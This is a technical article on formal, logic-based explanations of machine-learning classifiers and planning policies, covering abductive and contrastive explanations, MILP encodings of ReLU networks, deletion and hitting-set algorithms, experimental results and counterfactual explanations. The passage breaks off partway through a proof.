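# Formal explanations of machine-learning models and neural planning policies

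## What counts as a formal explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of methods that help people understand the outputs of machine-learning models. A neural network passes its input through many layers of numerical weights, and people can't tell from the weights why it produced a given output. Most of the popular XAI methods are heuristic. They probe the model's behaviour near an input and return a summary that may be wrong. Formal explanation, a younger branch dating from about 2018, has a stricter standard. It treats the model as a mathematical object and returns a set of input values together with a proof that those values force the output. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a case without such a proof, in which a heuristic method's explanation of a declined loan application fitted an approved one equally well.

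### Sufficient features

The simplest setting is a classifier, a function κ that takes an input with a fixed list of features and returns one of finitely many classes. Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a guarantor (G), an income (I) and debts (D). It approves the loan if there is a guarantor, or if the applicant has income and no debt:

approve = G ∨ (I ∧ ¬D)

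Eight applicants are possible, and the rule approves five of them. One of the five has a guarantor, an income and no debt. Why did she get the loan?

One correct answer is that she has a guarantor. Hold that fact fixed, change the other two in any way, and all four resulting applicants get the loan. It is just as correct to say that she has an income and no debt, because with both of those in place the presence of a guarantor makes no difference. Each answer is an abductive explanation: a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision for every allowed value of the other features. For an input v with decision c, a set of features S is an abductive explanation exactly when

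∀x ∈ F : ( xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S ) → κ(x) = c

where F is the feature space, the set of all possible inputs.

The complete input always passes this test, and so does {guarantor, income}, although the income is unnecessary there. Minimal explanations are of interest because they leave out such unnecessary features. An abductive explanation is minimal if dropping any single feature means it is no longer an explanation. {guarantor} is minimal because dropping its only feature leaves the empty set, which would be an explanation only if the lender approved everybody. {income, no debt} is also minimal. "No debt" can't be dropped because the lender refuses an applicant with an income, debts and no guarantor, and "income" can't be dropped because the lender refuses an applicant with no debts, no income and no guarantor.

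Marques-Silva shows that if no single feature can be removed from an explanation, then no smaller subset of any size is an explanation either, so the two conditions are equivalent. Adding a feature to an explanation only narrows the range of inputs it must cover, so every superset of an explanation is also an explanation. If some smaller subset worked, a set with just one feature removed would also work, because it would contain that subset.

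These are the applicant's only two minimal explanations. The shorter one, {guarantor}, is also her smallest explanation, meaning the abductive explanation with the fewest features. A minimal explanation is therefore not always the smallest, since {income, no debt} is minimal but has twice as many features as {guarantor}. The same thing happens in neural networks, even tiny ones. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with three binary inputs, all set to 1, in which the first two inputs together force the class and the third forces it alone.

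Terminology varies between papers. Marques-Silva calls any sufficient set a "weak" abductive explanation and reserves "abductive explanation" for minimal sets, whereas Bassan and colleagues call every sufficient set an explanation, as in the definition above. Minimal sets are also called "sufficient reasons" or "PI-explanations", while "minimum" or "cardinality-minimal" usually means smallest.

Marques-Silva argues that replacing opaque models with legible ones, such as the lender's rule, would not remove the need for explanations. His example is a decision tree learnt from games of tic-tac-toe. For one position, the path through the tree tests five squares, so a reader would naturally give five conditions as the reason for the outcome. Two are enough, because with an x in the bottom-right and top-right squares, the tree gives the same answer for all eight settings of the other three features.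 The number of unnecessary conditions on a path can grow arbitrarily large as the number of features increases.

### Why "abductive"

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it, such as seeing a wet street and supposing that it has rained. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, give the usual logical form. Given a theory T and an observation O, abduction looks for hypotheses H that are consistent with T and that, together with T, entail O. For a classifier, T is a logical description of the model, O is the decision, and each available hypothesis has the form "feature i has the value it actually has". These hypotheses are always consistent with T, because the actual input makes them all true at once.

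The term "abduction" fits a little oddly here, because someone who infers rain from a wet street is guessing at something unseen, while the lender already knows every fact about the applicant and only wants to know which of them suffice for the decision. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, go further and call the term misused, because abduction in general is not restricted to sample points. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, respond with a construction that turns any yes-or-no classifier and input into a textbook abduction problem, whose subset-minimal solutions are exactly the minimal explanations. That seems to justify the name, since it makes these explanations a special case of abduction.

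A more serious complaint remains, which is that an explanation that fixes a numeric feature such as income at its exact value applies only to applicants with that exact income. In a continuous feature space, the set of such applicants has zero volume. Labbaf and colleagues would allow as an explanation any logical formula that implies the class, including formulas that relate one feature to another, such as a patient's age to her cholesterol level.

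### The entailment check

The definition covers every possible input. Fifty yes-or-no features give more than a quadrillion inputs, so they can't be checked one by one, as the lender's could. Instead, a solver can search for a single exception. The solver takes the model written as a set of constraints, the actual values of the features in S, and the requirement that the decision be something other than c. S is an explanation if no input satisfies all of these, and any input that does is a counterexample.

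This is the entailment check. For {guarantor}, the constraints are G and ¬(G ∨ (I ∧ ¬D)), which contradict each other, so the set passes. For {income}, a solver would return the applicant with an income, debts and no guarantor as a counterexample. Repeating the check to test whether each feature can be dropped reduces a complete input to a minimal explanation.

Several kinds of solver can do the job:

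- SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a propositional formula, and they routinely cope with millions of variables.
- SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") do the same for formulas that also contain, for example, integer or real arithmetic.
- MILP solvers (for "mixed-integer linear programming") handle linear constraints over real and whole-number variables.
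- Neural-network verifiers take a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and search for an input that meets both.

All of these can take a long time to compute in the worst case. The verification problem for neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses verifiers that only compute bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out a change of class, the guarantee is as strong as any other, but a set that fails this test may still be an explanation, because the bounds may be too loose to confirm it.

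Boumazouza and colleagues also restrict the guarantee to inputs within a stated distance ε of the original, for instance images in which no pixel differs from it by more than ε. An abductive explanation with this restriction is called a bounded explanation. A small ε tends to give shorter explanations, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the explanation has to hold for fewer inputs. If ε is large enough to cover the whole feature space, a bounded explanation is the same as an ordinary abductive explanation.

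### Other questions about a decision

Marques-Silva pairs the abductive explanation, which answers "Why this decision?", with the contrastive explanation, which answers "Why not a different one?". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features where changing only those features can change the decision. The successful applicant has two, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. Each shares at least one feature with every one of her minimal abductive explanations, as contrastive explanations always do.

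A counterfactual explanation is a concrete altered input, usually close to the original, that gets a different decision. In this case, it could be an applicant who has an income but also has debts and no guarantor. It shows what would have had to be different, which is often what a refused applicant most wants to know.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure its share in the decision. For example, LIME fits a simple model to samples near the input, and SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory.

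These answers are not interchangeable. The lender could not tell from a high score for the guarantor whether a guarantor is enough for approval, or from knowing that a guarantor is enough how important it is compared with an income.

### From one decision to a sequence

A policy maps each state of the world to the next action. When there are finitely many actions, a policy is formally a classifier whose classes are the actions, so the definition of an abductive explanation applies to a single action almost unchanged. In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) state the definition in terms of a partial state, which assigns values to some of the variables that describe a state. A partial state explains an action if the policy returns that action in every full state that has those values.

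A sequence of actions is harder to explain than a single action, because each action after the first depends on a state that earlier actions helped produce. In Selvey and colleagues' running example, a driver must cross a toll road but has neither a pass nor cash. The policy has her go to a cash machine, withdraw cash, drive to the toll gate and pay. She can pay at the gate because she has cash by then. But an explanation of the whole sequence must be a condition on the starting state, where the relevant fact is that she has no cash, since otherwise she would have no reason to go to the machine. Finding such conditions requires both a description of the policy and a model of how each action changes the world.

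The entailment check also takes more computation. The direct method encodes one copy of the network for every step, and Bassan and colleagues warn that the time for each check may then grow exponentially. Explaining each step separately and pooling the results avoids the large encoding. The pooled set guarantees the sequence, but it may contain unnecessary features, because a value fixed at the first step may already determine the second.

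Work on explaining behaviour over time is still at an early stage. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) define sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for systems specified in temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds next, always or eventually.

### Origins

The central notion, the prime implicant, is much older than machine learning. In the theory of Boolean functions, an implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if removing any condition would break that guarantee. The lender's rule has two prime implicants for approval, G and I ∧ ¬D, and two for refusal, ¬G ∧ ¬I and ¬G ∧ D. These describe the classifier as a whole. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) counts a prime implicant as an abductive explanation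 of a particular case only if it is true of that case. An applicant with a guarantor, an income and debts satisfies only G and so has one abductive explanation. An applicant with debts but no guarantor or income satisfies both prime implicants for refusal and so has two.

According to Marques-Silva, AI researchers began using abduction in the early 1970s and trying to explain the output of AI systems later that decade. Two teams then independently applied this logical tradition to trained classifiers.

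The first team, Shih, Choi and Darwiche, published *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* in 2018. A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from the features and outputs yes when the probability reaches a threshold. The team compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same output on every input and is well suited to logical queries. In their university-admissions example, a student with work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades is admitted. The decision has three minimal explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first-time application and a passed exam; or good grades, a first-time application and a passed exam.

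Shih and colleagues' larger example was a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. For one Republican, the decision had 30 minimal explanations, and the shortest two each listed nine votes. Across all the classifier's decisions, the lengths ranged from nine to thirteen votes. The explanations are this long because they must guarantee the prediction however the remaining votes go. Shih and colleagues also asked a less demanding question, how few of the same man's yes votes would keep the prediction if all his other votes were no, and found that three were enough.

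The compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the compilation method was specific to Bayesian networks. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; presented at AAAI 2019) uses no such diagram. Its approach requires that the model can be written as a set of constraints and that a solver for those constraints can answer entailment queries. Neural networks meet both requirements, at least when they are small.

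## The 2019 method: explaining a neural network with a constraint solver

Ignatiev and colleagues find explanations through a series of entailment checks. For every model and solver, they use the same rule to choose which sets of features to check, and the feature space can be infinite. One toy classifier in the paper takes a pair of integers and returns class 2 only if both are zero or negative. For the pair (3, 2), which gets class 1, either number alone is a minimal explanation, although it has to guarantee class 1 for infinitely many pairs. The paper's main case is the neural network, where the constraints take more work to write.

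### Writing a network as constraints

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints. The weighted sum is already linear, but ReLU has a kink at 0. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, deal with the kink by giving each neuron two extra variables, s and z. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights a₁ to aₙ, bias b and output y, the constraints are:

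a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b = y − s

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}

z = 1 → y ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

The variable s holds the size of a negative total, which ReLU replaces with 0, and z records whether the total is positive or negative. If the total is 3, then y = 3, s = 0 and z = 0. If the total is −3, then y = 0, s = 3 and z = 1.

Without z, the constraints would not determine the output. If the total is 3, the correct values are y = 3 and s = 0, but y = 5 and s = 2 would also satisfy the first two lines, so the solver could return outputs that the network never produces. To prevent this, at least one of y and s has to be zero. Fischetti and Jo point out that the condition y·s ≤ 0 would ensure this but is not linear, and that minimising y + s would alter the network. The binary variable z avoids both problems. With it, each input has exactly one matching set of neuron outputs, the ones the network would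 compute. Fischetti and Jo don't claim to have invented the model, since another group had independently proposed a similar one.

Modern solvers accept the two implications directly, as "indicator constraints". The older alternative is to write each as an inequality such as y ≤ M(1 − z), where M is a number that y can never exceed. This "big-M" version needs a good upper bound for every neuron, which is why Ignatiev and colleagues preferred indicator constraints.

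Good bounds speed up the solver. Fischetti and Jo used their encoding to look for adversarial examples, slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. On a network with hidden layers of 20, 10, 8 and 8 neurons, the solver finished 64% of the searches within five minutes. When they computed tight bounds for each neuron in advance, it finished all of them, and the mean time fell from 158.5 to 12.1 seconds. On their largest test network, with 70 hidden neurons, the share of searches finished rose from 7% to 67%.

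To encode a whole network, one writes these constraints for every neuron and uses each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. Many classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns the final outputs into probabilities. The encoding can leave out this step because it never changes which output is largest.

The last requirement is that the decision be different. With two classes, this is a single inequality, with the rival's output at least as large as the winner's. With more classes, any one of the rivals can meet this condition, but a MILP solver can't take an "or" directly. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) encodes the "or" by adding a binary variable for each rival output.

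### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and two outputs:

y₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

The larger output determines the class. For the input (1, 0), the outputs are y₁ = 2.5 and y₂ = 0.4, so the network returns class 1. The solver receives the following constraints:

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = y₁ − s₁

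x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 = y₂ − s₂

z₁ = 1 → y₁ ≤ 0, z₁ = 0 → s₁ ≤ 0

z₂ = 1 → y₂ ≤ 0, z₂ = 0 → s₂ ≤ 0

y₁, y₂, s₁, s₂ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, z₁, z₂ ∈ {0, 1}

y₂ ≥ y₁

The last line describes the exception that the solver is looking for. A tie counts as an exception too.

Fixing x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee class 1. Adding this constraint makes the first total 2.5 − x₂ and the second 0.4 + x₂. Both are positive for every allowed x₂, so z₁ and z₂ must be 0 and the outputs equal the totals. An exception would need 0.4 + x₂ ≥ 2.5 − x₂, which means x₂ ≥ 1.05. No allowed value is that large, so {x₁} is an explanation.

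For x₂ = 0, the first total is 2x₁ + 0.5, which is always positive, but the second is x₁ − 0.6, which can have either sign, so the solver has to check two cases. If z₂ = 1, then y₂ = 0, and an exception would require 2x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 0. If z₂ = 0, then y₂ = x₁ − 0.6, and an exception would require x₁ ≤ −1.1. Both are impossible, so {x₂} is also an explanation.

Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so the check can take a very long time on a large network.

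The empty set is not an explanation, because when neither input is fixed, the solver can return (0, 1), where y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.4, so the network outputs class 2. The decision therefore has exactly two minimal explanations, {x₁} and {x₂}.

### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion algorithm finds one minimal explanation:

1. Start with all the features at their actual values.
2. Pick a feature that has not yet had its turn, and run the entailment check without it.
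3. If the check passes, drop the feature for good. If the solver finds a counterexample, keep the feature.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

Explaining an input with n features takes n solver calls. Boumazouza and colleagues trace the procedure to 1991 work by Chinneck and Dravnieks, before its use in explainable AI.

The algorithm needs only one pass, because a feature it keeps can't become unnecessary after later deletions. It keeps a feature when some counterexample agrees with all the other features in the set at that point. Later deletions only make the set smaller, so the same counterexample still agrees with the other features that remain.

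The order of the features can change the explanation. In the small network, suppose the algorithm tests x₁ first. The check passes with x₂ = 0 alone, so the algorithm drops x₁. It then has to keep x₂, because the empty set fails, and it returns {x₂}. If it tests x₂ first, it returns {x₁}. Both answers are correct, and a user who sees only one would not know that the other exists.

The order can also change the length of the explanation. For the lender's applicant with a guarantor, an income and no debt, an algorithm that tests the guarantor first drops it and returns {income, no debt}. If it tests the guarantor last, it drops the other two features and returns {guarantor}.

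### Finding a smallest explanation

Deletion only checks whether a counterexample exists, while the hitting-set algorithm also uses the set D of features on which the counterexample differs from the original input. Every explanation must include at least one feature from D. Otherwise, the counterexample would match the original input on every feature in the explanation and still get a different prediction.

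The algorithm keeps a list of these difference sets, which is empty at first, and repeats two steps:

1. Find a smallest hitting set of the list, meaning a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every set on it.
2. Run the entailment check on that hitting set. If the check passes, return it. If it fails, add the new counterexample's difference set to the list.

A hitting set that passes the check must be a smallest explanation, because every explanation hits every set on the list and no set smaller than this one does.

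For the lender's applicant, the first hitting set is empty because there are no sets to hit yet. The check fails, and the solver might return an applicant with no guarantor, no income and no debts. This applicant differs from the original in guarantor and income, so {guarantor, income} goes on the list. The algorithm might then pick {income}. This check also fails, because the lender refuses someone with an income, debts and no guarantor, so {guarantor, debt} joins the list. Guarantor is the only feature in both sets, and {guarantor} passes the check. In this example, the two difference sets happen to be the applicant's two contrastive explanations.

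The algorithm adapts earlier work on abduction in propositional logic. In *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016), Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva improved an existing hitting-set method and exponentially reduced the number of solver calls.

Even so, a smallest explanation is much harder to find than a minimal one. One solver check per feature is enough to show that an explanation is minimal, by confirming that it fails without that feature, but showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every set with fewer features. If the smallest explanation of a decision with 20 features contains ten of them, the counterexamples must together rule out all 167,960 sets of nine. A counterexample that changes only a few features rules out many sets, but one that changes all of them, like (0, 1) in the small network, rules out only the empty set. In the worst case the number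 of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features, and the problem belongs to a harder complexity class than NP. Each round also requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is itself a difficult problem.

### Results on tabular data

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each. For each dataset, they trained a network that had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and was at least 92% accurate. They then tried to explain the network's decision on every sample, using a laptop and a time limit of 30 minutes per dataset.

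With a MILP solver, deletion finished on all 12 datasets. The average time per explanation ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 seconds across datasets, and the slowest single explanation took 2.75 seconds. The best SMT solver failed to finish on one dataset and was usually slower on the others, although its average time was lower on two. The table gives the MILP results for six datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal: mean size | Minimal: mean time (s) | Smallest: mean size | Smallest: mean time (s) |
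|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Australian | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 | timed out | timed out |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | timed out | timed out |

Minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, with dataset averages ranging from 28.5% for the voting records to about 87% for the Glass dataset. For some decisions on the Australian dataset, one feature out of 14 was enough. But on nine of the 12 datasets, at least one decision needed the complete input as its explanation. The guarantee still holds in such a case, but it is useless because no features have been ruled out.

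Smallest explanations averaged 52.6% of the features on nine datasets; the hitting-set algorithm timed out on the other three. Minimal explanations averaged 60.5% across all twelve datasets but about 58.2% on those nine, so the saving there was between five and six percentage points, or slightly less than one feature per explanation. The largest saving was two features, on Hepatitis, where the mean time rose almost fiftyfold. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of smallest explanations questionable, and these results support that assessment.

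A limit of thirty minutes for a dataset of 691 samples allows about 2.6 seconds per decision. A timeout therefore shows that explanations took longer than this on average, but it doesn't show that any particular decision could not be explained.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, used the same kind of encoding with a current solver and a newer laptop. Their networks had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons, and their 21 datasets had between 7 and 60 features. They found minimal explanations for all 3,755 decisions they tested, in an average of 0.24 seconds each. Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for small networks on tabular data.

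### The comparison on voting records

One result in the 2019 paper appears to improve on the earlier method of Shih and colleagues, whose shortest explanations for one Republican member of Congress listed nine of his 16 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same dataset and explained the prediction for the same man using three, four, five and five votes. They call the result impressive and suggest that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian networks, or may allow a more "aggressive" interpretation.

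Both methods are exact and return minimal sets of features under the same definition, so they would choose from the same collection of explanations if applied to the same classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the solver-based method is better at explaining. The nine-vote length comes from the Bayesian classifier. None of the 506 minimal explanations that Shih and colleagues counted for it is shorter, so no method could have found one with fewer votes.

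Larger experiments in 2026 support the same point. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva trained neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees, on the same data. They then used exact methods to explain the same 3,755 inputs for both. Minimal explanations averaged 19.7 features for the neural networks and 9.0 for the tree ensembles.

A short explanation also does not show that a model is good. A classifier that called every member of Congress a Republican would have the shortest explanations possible, because the empty set would explain every decision.

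The two methods differ in when the computation happens. Shih and colleagues first compile a classifier into a decision diagram, after which they can compute all the minimal explanations of a decision on the voting records in about 0.02 seconds. The solver-based method starts afresh for each decision and takes an average of 0.13 seconds to find a single explanation on this dataset. The computers and models were different, so these times are only a rough guide, but compilation could well be the better choice for someone who has a small classifier and wants many explanations.

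### Images of handwritten digits

Images are harder because every pixel is a feature. Ignatiev and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so deletion takes 784 solver calls. The MILP solver took about 53 seconds on average to find one minimal explanation. None of the SMT solvers produced any explanation within an hour, and no solver of either kind found a smallest explanation in that time.

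The explanations kept 63.9% of the pixels on average, or about 500 of 784, which makes them hard to interpret as reasons for the network's predictions.

Which pixels remained depended heavily on the order of deletion. When the algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. It could remove the early pixels because the later ones were still in place to rule out the other digit, but once the early pixels were gone, it had to keep the later ones. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that such an explanation is logically correct but gives the user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. They also tried removing the pixels farthest from the centre first, and dark pixels before light ones. Both orders gave different-looking explanations with the same guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues add that the order strongly affects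 the running time as well as the explanation's size.

None of the explanations shown for the digit 1 followed its shape. They show what stops this network from classifying the image as a 3, rather than what a 1 looks like. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area that some 3 would cover, so the inked pixels alone can't exclude a 3. An explanation therefore also needs pixels that are blank in this image but that a 3 would have filled.

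### Faster checks with the same guarantee

Two papers from 2026 speed up the deletion algorithm without changing the explanations it returns. Both use the observation that a solver works faster when it has more information about the range of each neuron.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run a fast test called Box before every solver call. Box fixes each feature in the set under test at its actual value, lets the other features vary over their full ranges, and uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest value in the winning output's range is higher than the highest value in every other output's range, the decision can't change and the solver isn't needed.

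In the small network above, let x₁ = 1 and let x₂ range from 0 to 1. Then y₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and y₂ between 0.4 and 1.4. The ranges don't overlap, so Box alone shows that x₂ can be dropped from the explanation. For the empty set, where neither input is fixed, Box gives 0 to 2.5 for y₁ and 0 to 1.4 for y₂. These ranges overlap, so the solver is needed to check whether x₁ can be dropped too.

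An overlap doesn't prove that the class can change, because Box ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. In an example from the paper, one output is the sum of two neurons whose highest values are 1.2 and 0.5, so Box gives it an upper bound of 1.7. No single input brings both neurons to their maximum, and the true upper bound is 1.4.

When Box is inconclusive, its ranges still help the solver. If a neuron's total must be positive, its output equals the total, and if the total can't be positive, the output is 0. In both cases the neuron needs no binary variable, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. Gomes and colleagues use a big-M encoding, in which tighter ranges also make the remaining inequalities stricter. Across their experiments, the ranges eliminated between 32% and 68% of the binary variables.

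They compared the original method with their own on 14 networks and five datasets. The table shows total times for a fixed set of 21 inputs for Sonar (60 features), 180 for Digits (64 features) and 20 for MNIST.

| Dataset | Network | Original method (s) | With Box (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 16.5 | 31.8 |
| Sonar | 8 layers of 12 neurons | 160.8 | 58.5 |
| Digits | 3 layers of 8 neurons | 186.6 | 189.1 |
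| Digits | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 3,505.4 | 375.8 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 neurons | 1,455.6 | 2,443.9 |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 9,170.6 | 2,513.2 |

The best result was an 89% reduction, on the largest Digits network. On the largest MNIST network, the time per image fell from almost eight minutes to about two. But the new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones, where the original solver calls were already quick and the extra arithmetic took more time than it saved.

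Gomes and colleagues also report that the time spent inside the solver on that network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. The second figure is doubtful. Box can only show that a feature can be removed, so each pixel that stays in an explanation still needs a solver call, and 0.13 seconds is very little for all the calls that 20 images require. The total time is therefore the safer measure. If the solver figure is right, almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds went on computing ranges and rewriting constraints, and a more efficient program might reduce that time considerably.

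The other paper, *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026), keeps the 2019 method's indicator constraints and divides the input space instead. It splits a feature's range at the midpoint and runs the entailment check on each half. The check passes for the whole range exactly when it passes for both halves, so if either half contains a counterexample, the feature being tested stays in the explanation.

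Splitting helps because neurons have narrower ranges within each half. In the small network, the first total, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, can have either sign when x₂ runs from 0 to 1. In the half where x₂ is at most 0.5, the total is never negative, so z₁ is unnecessary there. But each additional split feature doubles the number of pieces. Queiroz and colleagues stopped at three randomly chosen features, which gives eight pieces.

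The experiments used five tabular datasets and networks with two, three or four hidden layers of 16 neurons. With four hidden layers and three split features, the total time fell by 40% on Heart-Statlog, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds, and by 37% on Australian, from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds. With two hidden layers, splitting made the method slower on all five datasets. Overall, splitting three features saved time on only five of the 15 networks.

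Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the binary variables that splitting removes, but their results only partly support this. Splitting removed 23% of the binary variables on the four-layer Australian network, which fits the explanation, but fewer than 5% on Heart-Statlog, where the time fell most. On a three-layer network for the Auto dataset, splitting one feature reduced the time by 13% without removing any binary variables. They note that some other effect of splitting may explain that reduction. Until someone identifies that effect, no one can reliably predict whether splitting will help on a given network or which features to split.

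## Counterfactual explanations and their link to abductive ones

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, the same kind of counterexample that the deletion algorithm uses only as a reason to keep a feature.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a refused loan applicant learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. This explanation doesn't require her to understand the model or the lender to reveal how it works. Wachter and colleagues hope that such statements will help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They were writing about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as containing no legally binding right to an explanation.

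Suppose a trained model f gives a person with data x a score, and the person wants the score y′. The method looks for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, one minimises the sum for a fixed λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The same optimiser that trained the model can do this by adjusting the input and keeping the weights fixed.

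For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies in the data. A difference of £1,000 counts for less if incomes vary widely. A sum of absolute differences also tends to favour answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

### What the search does not guarantee

The formula specifies the nearest suitable input, but the search may not find it. The search improves its answer in small steps, so it can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues restart from several random points and keep the best result, which makes a poor answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

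The small network from the previous section has such a local minimum. It returns class 1 for the input (1, 0). Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in the two inputs, and a tie counts as a different decision, as before. At (0, 0.5) both outputs are 0, so this point is a counterfactual at a distance of 1.5. All the other counterfactuals in its immediate neighbourhood are farther from (1, 0), so a local search could stop there. But (0.9, 1) is also a counterfactual, since both outputs are 1.3, and its distance is only 1.1. A MILP solver that minimises the distance under the network's constraints would find this point and prove that no counterfactual is nearer.

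A recent benchmark suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran eight counterfactual methods on the same neural networks. On three of their four datasets, the APΔS method returned counterfactuals for at least 99% of requests, and these were on average 17% to 38% closer than those from Wachter's method. Wachter's method therefore can't have been consistently finding the nearest counterfactuals.

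Even with a perfect search, the nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. With straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual in the small network moves from (0.9, 1) to about (0.58, 0.84). Wachter and colleagues show the same effect with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. The table gives the answers for two students under three distance measures.

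| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, Black | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white |
| Squared differences | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, white |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1, white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, white |

The first measure treats one GPA point and one exam point as equally large changes, so it recommends grades that no student can get. The other two recommend a better exam score. Wachter and colleagues don't claim that one measure suits every case, and often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one.

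The method also changes each feature as if the others would stay the same. But someone who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which may count against her. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

### The hitting-set duality

A counterfactual gives some features new values that change the decision. The set of changed features therefore contains at least one contrastive explanation, but it may also contain features that didn't need to change. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the two notions coincide when distance is the number of changed features. The nearest counterfactual then changes exactly the features of a smallest contrastive explanation.

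Contrastive explanations are in turn closely tied to abductive ones. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each kind determines the other; the published version has the title *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. Call a hitting set minimal if it stops being a hitting set when any one member is dropped. The theorem has two halves:

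- The minimal abductive explanations of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations.
- The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of its minimal abductive explanations.

The proof needs only the definitions:

1. Suppose a set S has no feature in common with some contrastive explanation Y. Changing only the features in Y can change the decision, and this leaves every feature in S at its actual value. So S doesn't guarantee the decision and is not an abductive explanation.
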